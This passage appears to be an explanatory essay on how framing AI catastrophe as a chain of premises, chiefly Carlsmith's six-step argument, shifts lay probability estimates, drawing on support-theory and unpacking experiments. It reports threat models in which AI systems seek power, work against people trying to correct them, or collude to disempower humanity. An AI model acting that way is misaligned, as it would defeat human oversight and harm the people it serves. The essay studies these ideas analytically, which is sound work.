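# How showing AI catastrophe as a chain of steps changes the public's probability judgments

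## Showing AI catastrophe as a chain of steps

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often describe a series of steps: people build sufficiently powerful systems, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, attempts to stop them fail, and humanity loses control of its future. A premise chain presents a risk as steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. Philosophers and forecasters use this format because it shows where they disagree. People outside the field also encounter it in articles and talks, and form an impression of how likely the catastrophe is.

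It is hard to predict whether the steps will raise or lower that impression. One reason to expect a rise is that a story with causes and motives can feel more likely than the outcome alone. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and rank the likelihood of several possible police findings. For half the students, the list included the statement that the man had killed one of his employees, and 23 per cent of them ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. For the other half, the statement added that he had killed the employee to prevent him from talking to the police, and the share rose to 50 per cent. Yet a killing from that motive is only one kind of killing, so it cannot be more probable than a killing for any reason.

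One reason to expect a chain of steps to lower people's probability estimates is that each added requirement can only lower the probability of the whole chain or leave it unchanged. A reader who combines six uncertain steps correctly may reach a lower estimate than she would have guessed offhand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable.

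### Carlsmith's six premises

A much-discussed chain, about AI systems that seek power, comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A capable system with almost any goal has some reason to gain resources and influence, since these help with most goals, and if its goals are faulty, it may work against people who try to correct it. In a March 2022 lecture, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith contrasted such a system with a nuclear meltdown, which does great damage but doesn't try to prevent the clean-up.

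The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how having power would affect those plans. The table below puts his six premises, which all cover the period up to 2070, in plainer words. The last column shows the running product of the probabilities.

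| Step | His 2021 figure, if the earlier steps have happened | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
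| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include extinction or a permanent loss of control that left people alive.

The two 40 per cent estimates, for steps 3 and 5, lower the total most. On step 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways. He was much less sure that it would be very difficult to build one that only had to behave well in the conditions it would actually meet, and he thought that testing, regulation and liability would expose or discourage many systems that behaved badly. On step 5, he saw a wide gap between $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment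 of all humanity. He thought the world might respond effectively before the harm went that far, though he called this far from certain.

He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this type could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

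In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gave no new figures for the steps. Faster progress in AI could not account for the whole change. Even if step 1 were certain, the product would reach only about 8 per cent with the other five figures unchanged, so he must also have changed his estimate for at least one later step or his allowance for routes outside the chain. Modest changes would be enough. Raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 60 per cent, for example, brings the original product to 11.6 per cent. He repeated "greater than 10%" when he published a shorter version in 2023. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about his move to a company that builds advanced AI, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the future of the human species, which is a broader claim and does not include the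 2070 date.

### Why each figure depends on the steps before it

The rule that permits the multiplication is the chain rule of probability. For two events it reads:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. In a longer chain, the probability of each new step is conditional on all the steps before it.

Suppose a hospital loses power only if the grid fails and its own generator then fails too. The grid has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year. The generator fails in 5 per cent of routine tests, but its chance of failing during a grid failure is 20 per cent, because the storms that bring down the grid also tend to flood the basement where the generator stands. The risk of a blackout is therefore 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent. An engineer who used the figure from the routine tests would get 0.5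 per cent, a quarter of the actual risk.

The same thing happens in the AI chain. Carlsmith put step 4 as high as 65 per cent because he was assuming steps 2 and 3, that people have strong reasons to build these systems and that the dangerous ones are much easier to make. Someone estimating, without those assumptions, how likely such systems are to cause $1 trillion of damage by 2070 would have to allow for the chance that nobody can build them. On his figures, the answer would be about 13.5 per cent if the damage can come about only through the first three steps. Using 13.5 per cent instead of 65 lowers the final product from 5 per cent to about 1, because it counts the doubts about steps 1 to 3 twice.

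His appendix has a smaller example, in which he shortened the chain to three premises and left out the one about incentives. His figure for the difficulty of building safe systems fell from 40 to 35 per cent, because without strong incentives he expected fewer unsafe systems to look worth using.

This is hard for a lay reader. To rate step 5 properly, she has to imagine a world where AI has already caused a trillion-dollar disaster, and judge what would happen next in that world rather than in today's. Carlsmith warned that people may not fully manage this. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise pushes the product too low. Yudkowsky calls the resulting underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. But Carlsmith added that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to happen.

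### Chains and pathway lists

A pathway list instead sets out several routes to a disaster, any one of which would be enough. The same hospital might lose its water because a main bursts (3 per cent this year), the supply becomes contaminated (2 per cent) or the pumps break (4 per cent). If no two of these can happen in the same year, the chance of losing water is the sum, 9 per cent. If they are independent, the chance is about 8.7 per cent, because they will sometimes coincide.

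Adding an event lowers the total probability if all the events must happen, and raises it if any one of them is enough. If three independent events each have a 50 per cent chance, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that all three happen and an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one does. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls models that require every event conjunctive and models that require only one disjunctive. It gives Carlsmith's chain as an example of a conjunctive model, and its disjunctive example comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who has described several conditions, any of which could cause the catastrophe. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since real disasters can mix the two.

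*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, lists pathways to AI catastrophe with probabilities. Assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly able as a person, arrives by 2070, the essay estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 12 per cent. Loss of control over such a system contributes about 6 percentage points, and all other AI-related routes contribute another 6. Carlsmith's chain covers only power-seeking, so even a reader who accepts every figure in it still lacks an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in general.

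Texts for the general public tend to mix the forms. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article from a careers-advice organisation, draws on Carlsmith's report and divides its case into five claims:

- people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals;
- such systems may seek power;
- they could succeed in disempowering humanity;
- people might create them without enough safeguards;
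- work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

The claim about neglect is a reason to work on the problem and should not be counted when calculating its probability. The claim about success lists three possible pathways: one extraordinarily intelligent system, a huge number of coordinated copies, or many different systems in collusion. Readers therefore see conditions that must all hold alongside alternatives of which only one must, and the article gives no probabilities for the individual claims to help them tell the two apart.

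A chain of steps can also be presented as a list of ways to stay safe, since this particular catastrophe requires all six steps and is avoided if any one of them fails to happen. On Carlsmith's figures, the 95 per cent chance of escape comprises 35 points because nobody can build the systems, 13 because the incentives are weak, 31 because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to make, 7 because no trillion-dollar failure occurs, 8 because the damage stops short of total disempowerment, and a fraction of a point because disempowerment proves not to be a catastrophe. Carlsmith also wrote a "we'll be fine" version of his argument to guard against effects of wording, and it gave the matching 95 per cent. The match is not evidence that wording is harmless, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions, which a newcomer who saw only one of them could not do.

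### Direct estimates, multiplied estimates and finished totals

A study of premise chains can set people one of three quite different tasks, and it is easy to run their results together.

A person who reads the chain may give a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole outcome, weighing the steps however she likes. Alternatively, she may rate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and someone then multiplies her answers. She may never have believed the number this multiplied estimate produces. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in the premises himself without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 per cent, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Or she may see only a finished total, as readers of 80,000 Hours do when they learn that Carlsmith first put the risk at 5 per cent and later above 10. Her reaction then depends a good deal on whether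 she trusts Carlsmith and on what she thought before. Seeing 5 per cent may raise the estimate of someone who would have said 1 per cent and lower that of someone who would have said 30.

Real texts blur these distinctions. In the closing passage of his 2023 version, Carlsmith describes how likely the steps are in words ("more likely than not", "quite plausible", "plausible") and then states his overall probability. Anyone who gave an estimate after reading it would be responding to both the steps and the number.

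A reader might initially put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and raise her direct estimate to 8 per cent after seeing the chain. If she then rates each of the six steps at 50 per cent, the product is about 1.6 per cent. One researcher could correctly report that the chain raised her estimate, and another that it produced a figure below her starting point. Her answers may be inconsistent, although a direct estimate can properly include routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

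Experiments give reason to expect a gap in this direction. Tversky and Kahneman summed up earlier studies as showing that people generally judge the probability of a joint event to be higher than the product of the probabilities of its parts, which is called conjunctive overestimation. The conjunction fallacy is a more blatant error, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. One of their own experiments suggests that rating the steps can also change the judgment that follows. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 31 per cent made the mistake. So a direct estimate from someone who has just rated six premises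 may differ from that of someone who has only read them.

A higher estimate after reading a chain of steps is not necessarily a mistake, because the steps can give readers new information. Someone who had never thought about why a machine might seek power may reasonably raise her estimate after reading the reason. People would be committing the conjunction fallacy only if they gave the six-step story a higher probability than catastrophe by any route, whether the same person judged both or comparable groups judged one each.

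### The comparison nobody has made

Psychologists have run many experiments in which one group judges how likely an outcome is and another judges the same outcome with a cause or further details attached. These experiments were about crimes, illnesses, floods and diplomatic crises rather than AI. Forecasters have rated Carlsmith's premises one at a time, but they are not the general public. Other researchers have shown lay people arguments for AI catastrophe and recorded their estimates, or varied the form in which people give a probability.

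No published experiment seems to have shown the same AI risk to two random groups of lay people, with its steps for one group and without them for the other, and asked both for a direct estimate of its probability. Claims that a chain of premises makes the public more worried, or less, are still inferences from related results. The experiment would not be difficult to run. A chain makes a text longer and adds reasons for concern, so the group that sees no steps would need to read ordinary prose of similar length that gives the same reasons. Otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the extra argument rather than the steps.

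## Causes of death: how listing alternatives changes an estimate

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment about causes of death in the United States. Some participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and their answers averaged 58 per cent. Others estimated the natural causes separately, giving 22 per cent for heart disease, 18 per cent for cancer and 33 per cent for all other natural causes. These estimates add up to 73 per cent, even though they cover the same deaths.

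This pattern is called subadditivity, which means that people give a whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. The two sets of answers can't both be right, but subadditivity alone doesn't show which is more accurate. Here the sum of the parts was closer to the truth, since natural causes account for more than nine in ten American deaths.

Either heart disease or cancer is enough to make a death natural, whereas every step of a premise chain must happen. The experiment therefore applies to such a chain only indirectly, through the alternative ways the chain can fail.

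### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities if one of them brings more evidence to mind. Support, written s, is the felt strength of that evidence. When exactly one of two hypotheses is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

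P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the focal hypothesis, the outcome someone is judging. B is the alternative hypothesis, which covers every outcome in which A does not happen. If the evidence that a train will be late feels three times as strong as the evidence that it will be on time, the judged probability of a late train is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so support has no natural unit. Support need not come from data. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of a student whose personality resembles the stereotype of an engineer. That resemblance may be all the support someone has for guessing that he studies engineering.

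Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the specific cases it covers. In an example from Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, the general description is that Joe will fly to Miami this year, and the specific cases are that he will fly there for business or for pleasure. With T for the trip, W for a work trip and H for a holiday, the theory assumes:

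s(T) ≤ s(W or H) ≤ s(W) + s(H)

The left-hand inequality means that naming the trip's two purposes makes it seem at least as well supported as before. The right-hand inequality means that people find at least as much total support when they judge each purpose separately as when they consider the pair together. Tversky and Koehler had assumed that the support for listed cases adds up, which would make the right-hand sign an equals sign. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky weakened that assumption because people sometimes rated a fully listed set of cases lower than the sum of its parts.

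The causes-of-death experiment compared the estimate for a general description with the sum of separate estimates for its parts. Hardly anyone who reads an article judges each item in a list and adds up the answers. Readers form one impression of the whole list, so the relevant gap is between the estimate for a general description and a single estimate for the list. That gap could be a good deal smaller than the one between 58 and 73 per cent.

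*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes a study in which Rottenstreich and Tversky gave people a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not result in a guilty verdict. Another judged the probability that the jury would either acquit or fail to agree. These are the same outcomes, but the median estimate was higher in the group that saw them named. A question about AI catastrophe has much the same form, since "no catastrophe", like "no guilty verdict", can come true in several ways that the words don't mention.

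Listing examples does not always raise the estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect, while listing atypical ones lowered the estimate.

### Naming the other possibilities

If listing examples of a hypothesis makes people judge it more likely, listing examples of the alternative should lower their estimate of the hypothesis. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* with 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory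 disease.

With the short list, the doctors assigned a probability of 50 per cent to everything other than the first two diagnoses. With the long list, they assigned it 69 per cent, and the average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 per cent, although they had no new information about the patient. In the formula's terms, the ratio of evidence against gastroenteritis to evidence for it was about 2.4 times as high with the long list.

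Listing alternatives also changed decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto the case of a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. Of those whose version gave only sinusitis as an example, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent of those whose version listed sinusitis and four more serious conditions.

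One might suspect that people simply overrate whatever a question happens to ask about. In that case, estimates for an outcome and its opposite should add up to more than 100 per cent. When some students judged the probability that a heart-attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others the probability that he would die during it, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which is 99 in total. The pattern changed when there were more than two outcomes. Four groups of experienced doctors in Tel Aviv each judged one possible outcome for the same patient:

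| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Each group had one outcome in front of it and the other three bundled together as "not this". The bundle lost out.

Another possible explanation is that people treat the question as a hint, assuming nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100 per cent.

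Given the survival result, asking how likely humanity is to keep control of AI, instead of how likely it is to lose control, should make little difference by itself. Carlsmith's "we'll be fine" version of his argument would have a different effect from the original mainly if it named specific ways we could be fine.

### Memory, attention and the size of a category

Tversky and Koehler offered two explanations for unpacking effects. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it can make known possibilities more prominent. The Stanford result could come from either, since a doctor might have forgotten about a kidney infection or merely given it little thought. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the Tel Aviv result. A doctor judging whether a patient will live more than ten years knows that the patient might live for only five, but she gives that possibility less weight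 than she would if asked about it.

People seem to judge a group of alternatives as a single thing. Brenner and Koehler illustrate this with an election in which a popular incumbent faces three challengers. Someone who judges the incumbent's chances may think of reasons he could lose, such as allegations about his business dealings, without considering each challenger's strengths. They then leave out evidence that favors a particular challenger.

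People should neglect the alternatives more when the hypothesis they are judging has strong support. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants learned one course that each student had taken and judged the probability of one major at a time. Only seven of the 115 gave totals of 100 per cent or less across the four majors. The totals were higher for courses that fit the social sciences well (statistics and Western civilisation) than for courses that don't (French literature and modern physics). Evidence that favoured all four majors raised all four estimates, although one major can become more probable only if at least one other becomes less probable.

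To model this, they used a discount w, the fraction of the alternatives' separate support that survives when people bundle them together:

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than zero

As support for one hypothesis grows, people give less weight to the support for its rivals. For example, someone with a compelling suspect in mind stops considering the other suspects individually.

Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, doubted that memory and prominence were the whole explanation. They pointed out that people asked "How probable is it that Russia hosts the world's largest prison?" rarely list other countries, though they could easily do so. Instead, people form a general impression, which includes a sense of how many other answers there might be. Naming a few alternatives makes the set of possible answers feel larger, including the part that nobody has named. Eva and Brooks called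 this implied numerosity.

Some evidence supports their account. Eva, Brooks and colleagues gave medical and technology students short case histories from their own fields. The more plausible the named alternatives were, the lower the students rated the focal diagnosis, and even alternatives that experts considered implausible lowered the rating on average. If a list worked only by reminding people, the most plausible alternatives should have had the least effect, because people would have thought of them anyway. A reader of an argument about AI may therefore become less worried on seeing a way to avoid catastrophe that she finds unconvincing, though a convincing one should affect her more.

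### Cars, lost hunters and the missile crisis

A fault tree is an engineering diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a version with several main branches missing. They should have moved the probability of the missing faults to the branch for all other problems, but they were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important. Merely adding detail had only small effects, which is a reason not to expect large effects from lists in general.

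People with experience of a real task show the same tendencies, though not uniformly. When somebody goes missing in the wilderness, search planners divide a search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also keep back some probability for "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), searches most often take too long because the person has left the search area and the planners are slow to extend it. Support theory suggests that planners give too little probability to the rest of the world because they consider it as a whole, while they consider the segments one by one.

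Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference who had planned an average of about 26 searches each. He showed them a map of a wooded area in Nova Scotia, with a boundary around the place where a fictional deer hunter had gone missing. They estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the boundary and the probability that he was outside. Rivers and lakes left only a few ways out. Half of the planners then rated five routes the hunter could have taken out of the area, and the other half rated five segments within it. All of them then gave the two overall estimates again.

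Planners who had considered the five routes raised their average estimate that the hunter was outside from 19 to 22 per cent, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16 to 14 per cent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the changes were small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had unpacked. Experience did not prevent the effect, as eight of those 11 came from the more experienced half of the sample.

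The planners gave much higher probabilities when they rated the separate routes. They initially put the probability that the hunter had left the area at 19 per cent, but their ratings of the five ways of leaving it added up to 72 per cent. Their second overall estimate was 22 per cent. Subadditivity appeared in 25 of the 32 planners, more than twice as many as changed their overall estimate in the predicted direction. People can therefore rate the parts much higher in total than the whole and still barely change their judgment of the whole. Hill's design may have kept that change small, since planners who had just given one overall estimate might have wanted to stay close to it. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating the causes-of-death figures as a forecast of how a list would change readers' estimates.

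Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics, who already knew how events had turned out. One experiment concerned the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union settled peacefully after coming close to war. Some of the experts divided the more violent ways the crisis could have ended into narrower cases, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. They gave violent endings a higher probability than did experts who judged those endings as a single group.

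Tetlock and Lebow thought that imagining specific alternatives could both help and harm experts' judgment. Experts strongly committed to a general theory of history tended to dismiss the idea that famous events had nearly gone another way, and imagining alternatives could make them less sure of this. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them. Estimates for natural causes of death could be checked against mortality statistics, but no comparable data exist to show which set of estimates about the missile crisis was better, or to check estimates of AI catastrophe.

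### The exits from a premise chain

Nobody has tested what follows on AI risk. It is a derivation from support theory, and the theory was built for alternatives.

Carlsmith's six steps do not divide catastrophe into cases. They are conditions that a single case has to meet, so the inequality for the trip to Miami gives no reason to think that naming them strengthens the catastrophe side. A causal story may do that by other means, as it did with the smuggler who killed an employee to silence him. But the other side of the question does divide into cases, namely the ways of staying safe. A chain of two steps has two such exits: step 1 fails, or step 1 holds and step 2 fails. They cannot both occur, and they cover everything except the catastrophe:

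(1 − p₁) + p₁ × (1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ is the probability of the first step, and p₂ is the probability of the second step given the first. Carlsmith's chain can fail at six points. A text that names them splits the alternative hypothesis into specific possibilities, as the longer list of diagnoses did, and should lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the catastrophe will happen by this route.

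Suppose a reader feels 1 unit of support for the catastrophe and 4 units for the vague thought that it won't happen. Her estimate is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. She then reads that the systems may be impossible to build in time, that there may be little reason to build them, that safe versions may be easy to make, and so on. If her support for "it won't happen" grows to 9 units, her estimate falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, even though she finds the catastrophe itself just as plausible as before.

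The size of that fall is invented, but the experiments suggest a rough range. Among the Stanford doctors, the relative strength of the alternatives grew by a factor of about 2.4, which would lower a 20 per cent estimate to just under 10 per cent. Among Hill's planners it grew by a factor of about 1.2, which would lower the estimate to 17 per cent. The planners are probably the better guide, because they gave an overall estimate after going through the exits, much as a reader would. The doctors had to divide 100 per cent among the listed options, so each new diagnosis needed a share of its own.

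The fall should also depend on how convincing the reader finds the danger. Suppose b in the discount formula is 0.1 and the six exits would have 10 units of support if the reader considered them separately. A sceptical reader with 1 unit of support for catastrophe gives the bundled exits 9 units, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Naming all six exits could lower her estimate only to about 9 per cent. A worried reader with 5 units of support for catastrophe gives the bundled exits 5 units and estimates 50 per cent, which naming them could lower to about 33 per cent. These are the largest falls the model allows, because they assume that a list restores all the support that bundling removed. If the model applies to AI, a list of exits would mostly affect people who are already alarmed.

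Most published chains, however, list the steps to catastrophe and leave readers to work out how it could be avoided. "Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones" implies an alternative, that safe systems might not be much harder to build, but readers have to think for a moment to see it. The experiments suggest that people seldom break a general possibility into specific ones without help. Putting a figure of 40 per cent beside the claim, or explaining what would happen if it were false, makes the alternative easier to notice. Two texts with identical premises could therefore have different effects, depending on whether they also describe how each premise might fail.

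Chains usually also contain arguments for their steps, which add support to the catastrophe. If support for both sides grows by the same factor, the estimate doesn't change. In the example above, naming the exits raises support for the alternative from 4 units to 9. If the arguments doubled support for catastrophe, the reader's estimate would be 2 / 11, or 18 per cent. If they tripled it, her estimate would be 25 per cent, higher than when she began. Support theory predicts that naming the exits lowers the estimate if nothing else changes, but it makes no firm prediction about the effect of a whole article.

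If the question is about AI catastrophe in general, a chain can also mislead because a world that avoids one disaster may still suffer another. For example, if nobody has a strong incentive to build power-seeking systems, a government could still use a weaker system to seize permanent control. A reader who thinks only of the ways out she has been shown may count such a world as safe, and the fault-tree experiment suggests she is unlikely to notice the missing route. The chain could then lower her estimate without good reason.

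A pathway list should have the opposite effect, because it unpacks the catastrophe itself. If it doubles the support for catastrophe from 1 unit to 2 and leaves the alternative at 4, the estimate rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Tetlock and Lebow's experts did something similar when they went through the violent endings of the missile crisis. The choice of pathways probably matters too. In four experiments with 1,115 participants in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that varied examples produced higher estimates than similar ones. For example, participants estimated the chance that an Italian businessman would visit a European city, with either Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki or Warsaw, Budapest and Prague given as examples. By the same reasoning, listing a rogue system, an engineered epidemic and an AI-assisted coup should raise an estimate more than listing three variations on the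 rogue system. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that a list often made an event seem less likely when people already had the details in mind.

The findings above concern a single estimate from someone who has read a list. Researchers who instead ask people to rate each pathway separately, then add up the answers, should expect the total to be too high even if the pathways never overlap. If they ask people to rate each exit separately and subtract the total from 100, the resulting estimate of catastrophe will be too low and can even be negative. Hill's planners gave the five segments of the search area a combined probability of 107 per cent, which would leave minus 7 per cent for the rest of the world.

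## Flea-borne infection: when more detail lowers an estimate

Listing the causes of a risk can also make it seem smaller. In *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2023), the business-school researchers Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told people that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered infection. One group read that all 58 per cent would catch it from a single kind of flea. Another group read seven sentences, each giving the percentage of people who would catch it from a different kind of flea, such as 8 per cent from one and 10 per cent from another, adding up to the same 58 per cent. Both groups then answered "In total, how likely are people to get this bacterial infection?" by moving a slider between "not likely at all" and "extremely likely". On average, the group that read the seven percentages chose a lower point.

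The fleas form a pathway list, since a bite from any one of them is enough. Support theory suggests that naming them should raise the estimate. According to UC San Diego's press release on the research, *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers*, the flea experiment had 390 participants in three groups. Those who saw only the fleas' names thought infection more likely, while those who also saw the percentages thought it less likely. The lower estimate therefore seems to come from the percentages rather than the list.

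Karmarkar and Kupor argue that a low percentage makes people think "that's unlikely", which then affects their judgment of the outcome's overall probability. They found the effect in 13 experiments, some of them about good outcomes such as winning money. The abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, also reports that learning of an extra low-probability pathway lowered people's estimates even when that pathway made the outcome objectively more probable.

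### A few very low answers

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, proposed the simpler explanation that some people miscalculate the probability. The seven percentages average about 8, so anyone who averages them instead of adding them will think the infection quite rare. Others may take 58 per cent as the chance of a bite and the smaller figures as the chance of infection after a bite, which also gives too low an answer. People can also easily lose track of the total. In five of the original experiments, people who saw the separate percentages never saw the total, and in two more they saw it only on an earlier page.

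If this explanation is right, most people should still answer near 58 per cent while a few answer far below it, whereas the whole set of answers should shift down if low numbers make everybody a little less worried. Ingendahl and colleagues checked the original data to see which had happened. In eight of the experiments the answers formed separate clusters, with most near the true total and a small group very low. The researchers also compared the low answers in one group with the low answers in the other, and so on up the range. In the flea experiment the gap was large among the lowest 10 to 20 per cent of answers and vanished higher up. All but two experiments showed a much larger gap at the low end.

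Averages hide this pattern. Suppose that 80 out of 100 readers still answer 58 per cent and the other 20 now answer 8 per cent. The average falls to 48 per cent, which looks like a ten-point drop in concern, although 80 of the readers haven't changed their minds.

One of the original experiments asked people to list their thoughts, to test whether low percentages prompt thoughts about how unlikely an event is. Ingendahl and colleagues found that 77 per cent of participants listed no such thoughts. About 5 per cent listed only such thoughts, and the effect disappeared when they were excluded.

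They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 recruits from Britain and the United States, and analysed the answers of the 192 who could remember which animal the text was about. This time they asked people to explain how they chose their point on the slider. Of those who saw the single percentage, 84 per cent mentioned the 58 figure in their explanation, compared with 61 per cent of those who saw the seven percentages.

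The effect was very large among people who did not mention the total (d = 1.17), but too small to distinguish from zero among those who did (d = 0.10). The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

This comparison can't show that losing track of the total caused the low answers. Someone who had already chosen a low answer may have invented a reason for it afterwards, as Ingendahl and colleagues acknowledged. Two coders judged whether each explanation followed the rules of probability, and at least one found a fault in 47 of the 192. Some of these faults were sensible points about the real world, such as that some people might not report an infection. The effect was smaller but still present (d = 0.40) among participants whose explanations both coders accepted.

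### What helped, and what survives

To test the cause more directly, Ingendahl and colleagues tried to make the total easier to grasp. In some experiments they added a pie chart of the separate percentages. In others, they had people solve a similar problem first. Before the flea scenario, people read that 8 per cent of a city's residents own a Ford, 11 per cent a Honda and so on, and then judged how likely residents are to own a car at all.

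| Scenario | How the total was split | Aid | Effect without the aid (d) | Effect with the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flea-borne infection | 58% among seven fleas | Pie chart | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Flea-borne infection | 58% among seven fleas | Practice problem | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Immune damage from lack of vitamin B12 | 96% among 21 proteins | Pie chart | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Allergic reaction to pollen | 86% between two pollens | Practice problem | 0.85 | 0.37 |

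The flea results come from three separate experiments with about 400 people each, so differences between the samples might have contributed to them. In the vitamin and pollen experiments, participants were randomly assigned to receive the aid or not, which makes those comparisons more reliable.

The practice problem removed the effect for the fleas but only about halved it for the pollens. The pollen result is the hardest to explain by bad arithmetic, because everyone had read that the total was 86 per cent and there were only two figures to add, 46 and 40. When the researchers left out people who could not recall the total, the difference between the groups shrank but did not disappear. The large effect that remained in the vitamin experiment is weaker evidence for a real change in how people feel about a risk, because people in the group with 21 percentages never saw the total, and only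 eight of them later gave it correctly as 96.

Karmarkar and Kupor's basic finding therefore holds: dividing a risk into small percentages lowers the average estimate. Their explanation is more doubtful, because much of the effect comes from a minority who misread the figures or forgot the total. Low numbers may still make some people think that an outcome is unlikely. They may also change what people mean by a point on the slider. Someone who has just read seven figures around 8 per cent may come to regard 58 as "extremely likely" or 8 as ordinary. Ingendahl and colleagues did not rule out either possibility.

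Part of the problem may be the wording of the question, since "in total" was evidently not clear enough for everybody. In a supplementary experiment, participants estimated how likely people were to get the infection from a specific flea, and then from any type of flea. The separate percentages had a strong effect on the first answer and none on the second.

### Strange examples

Listing atypical examples of an event can lower people's estimates of its probability, even when the list contains no numbers. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in England and the United States short descriptions, each followed by a question. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. For others,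 the question named "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions cover the same possibilities, since hating any type of pet would count.

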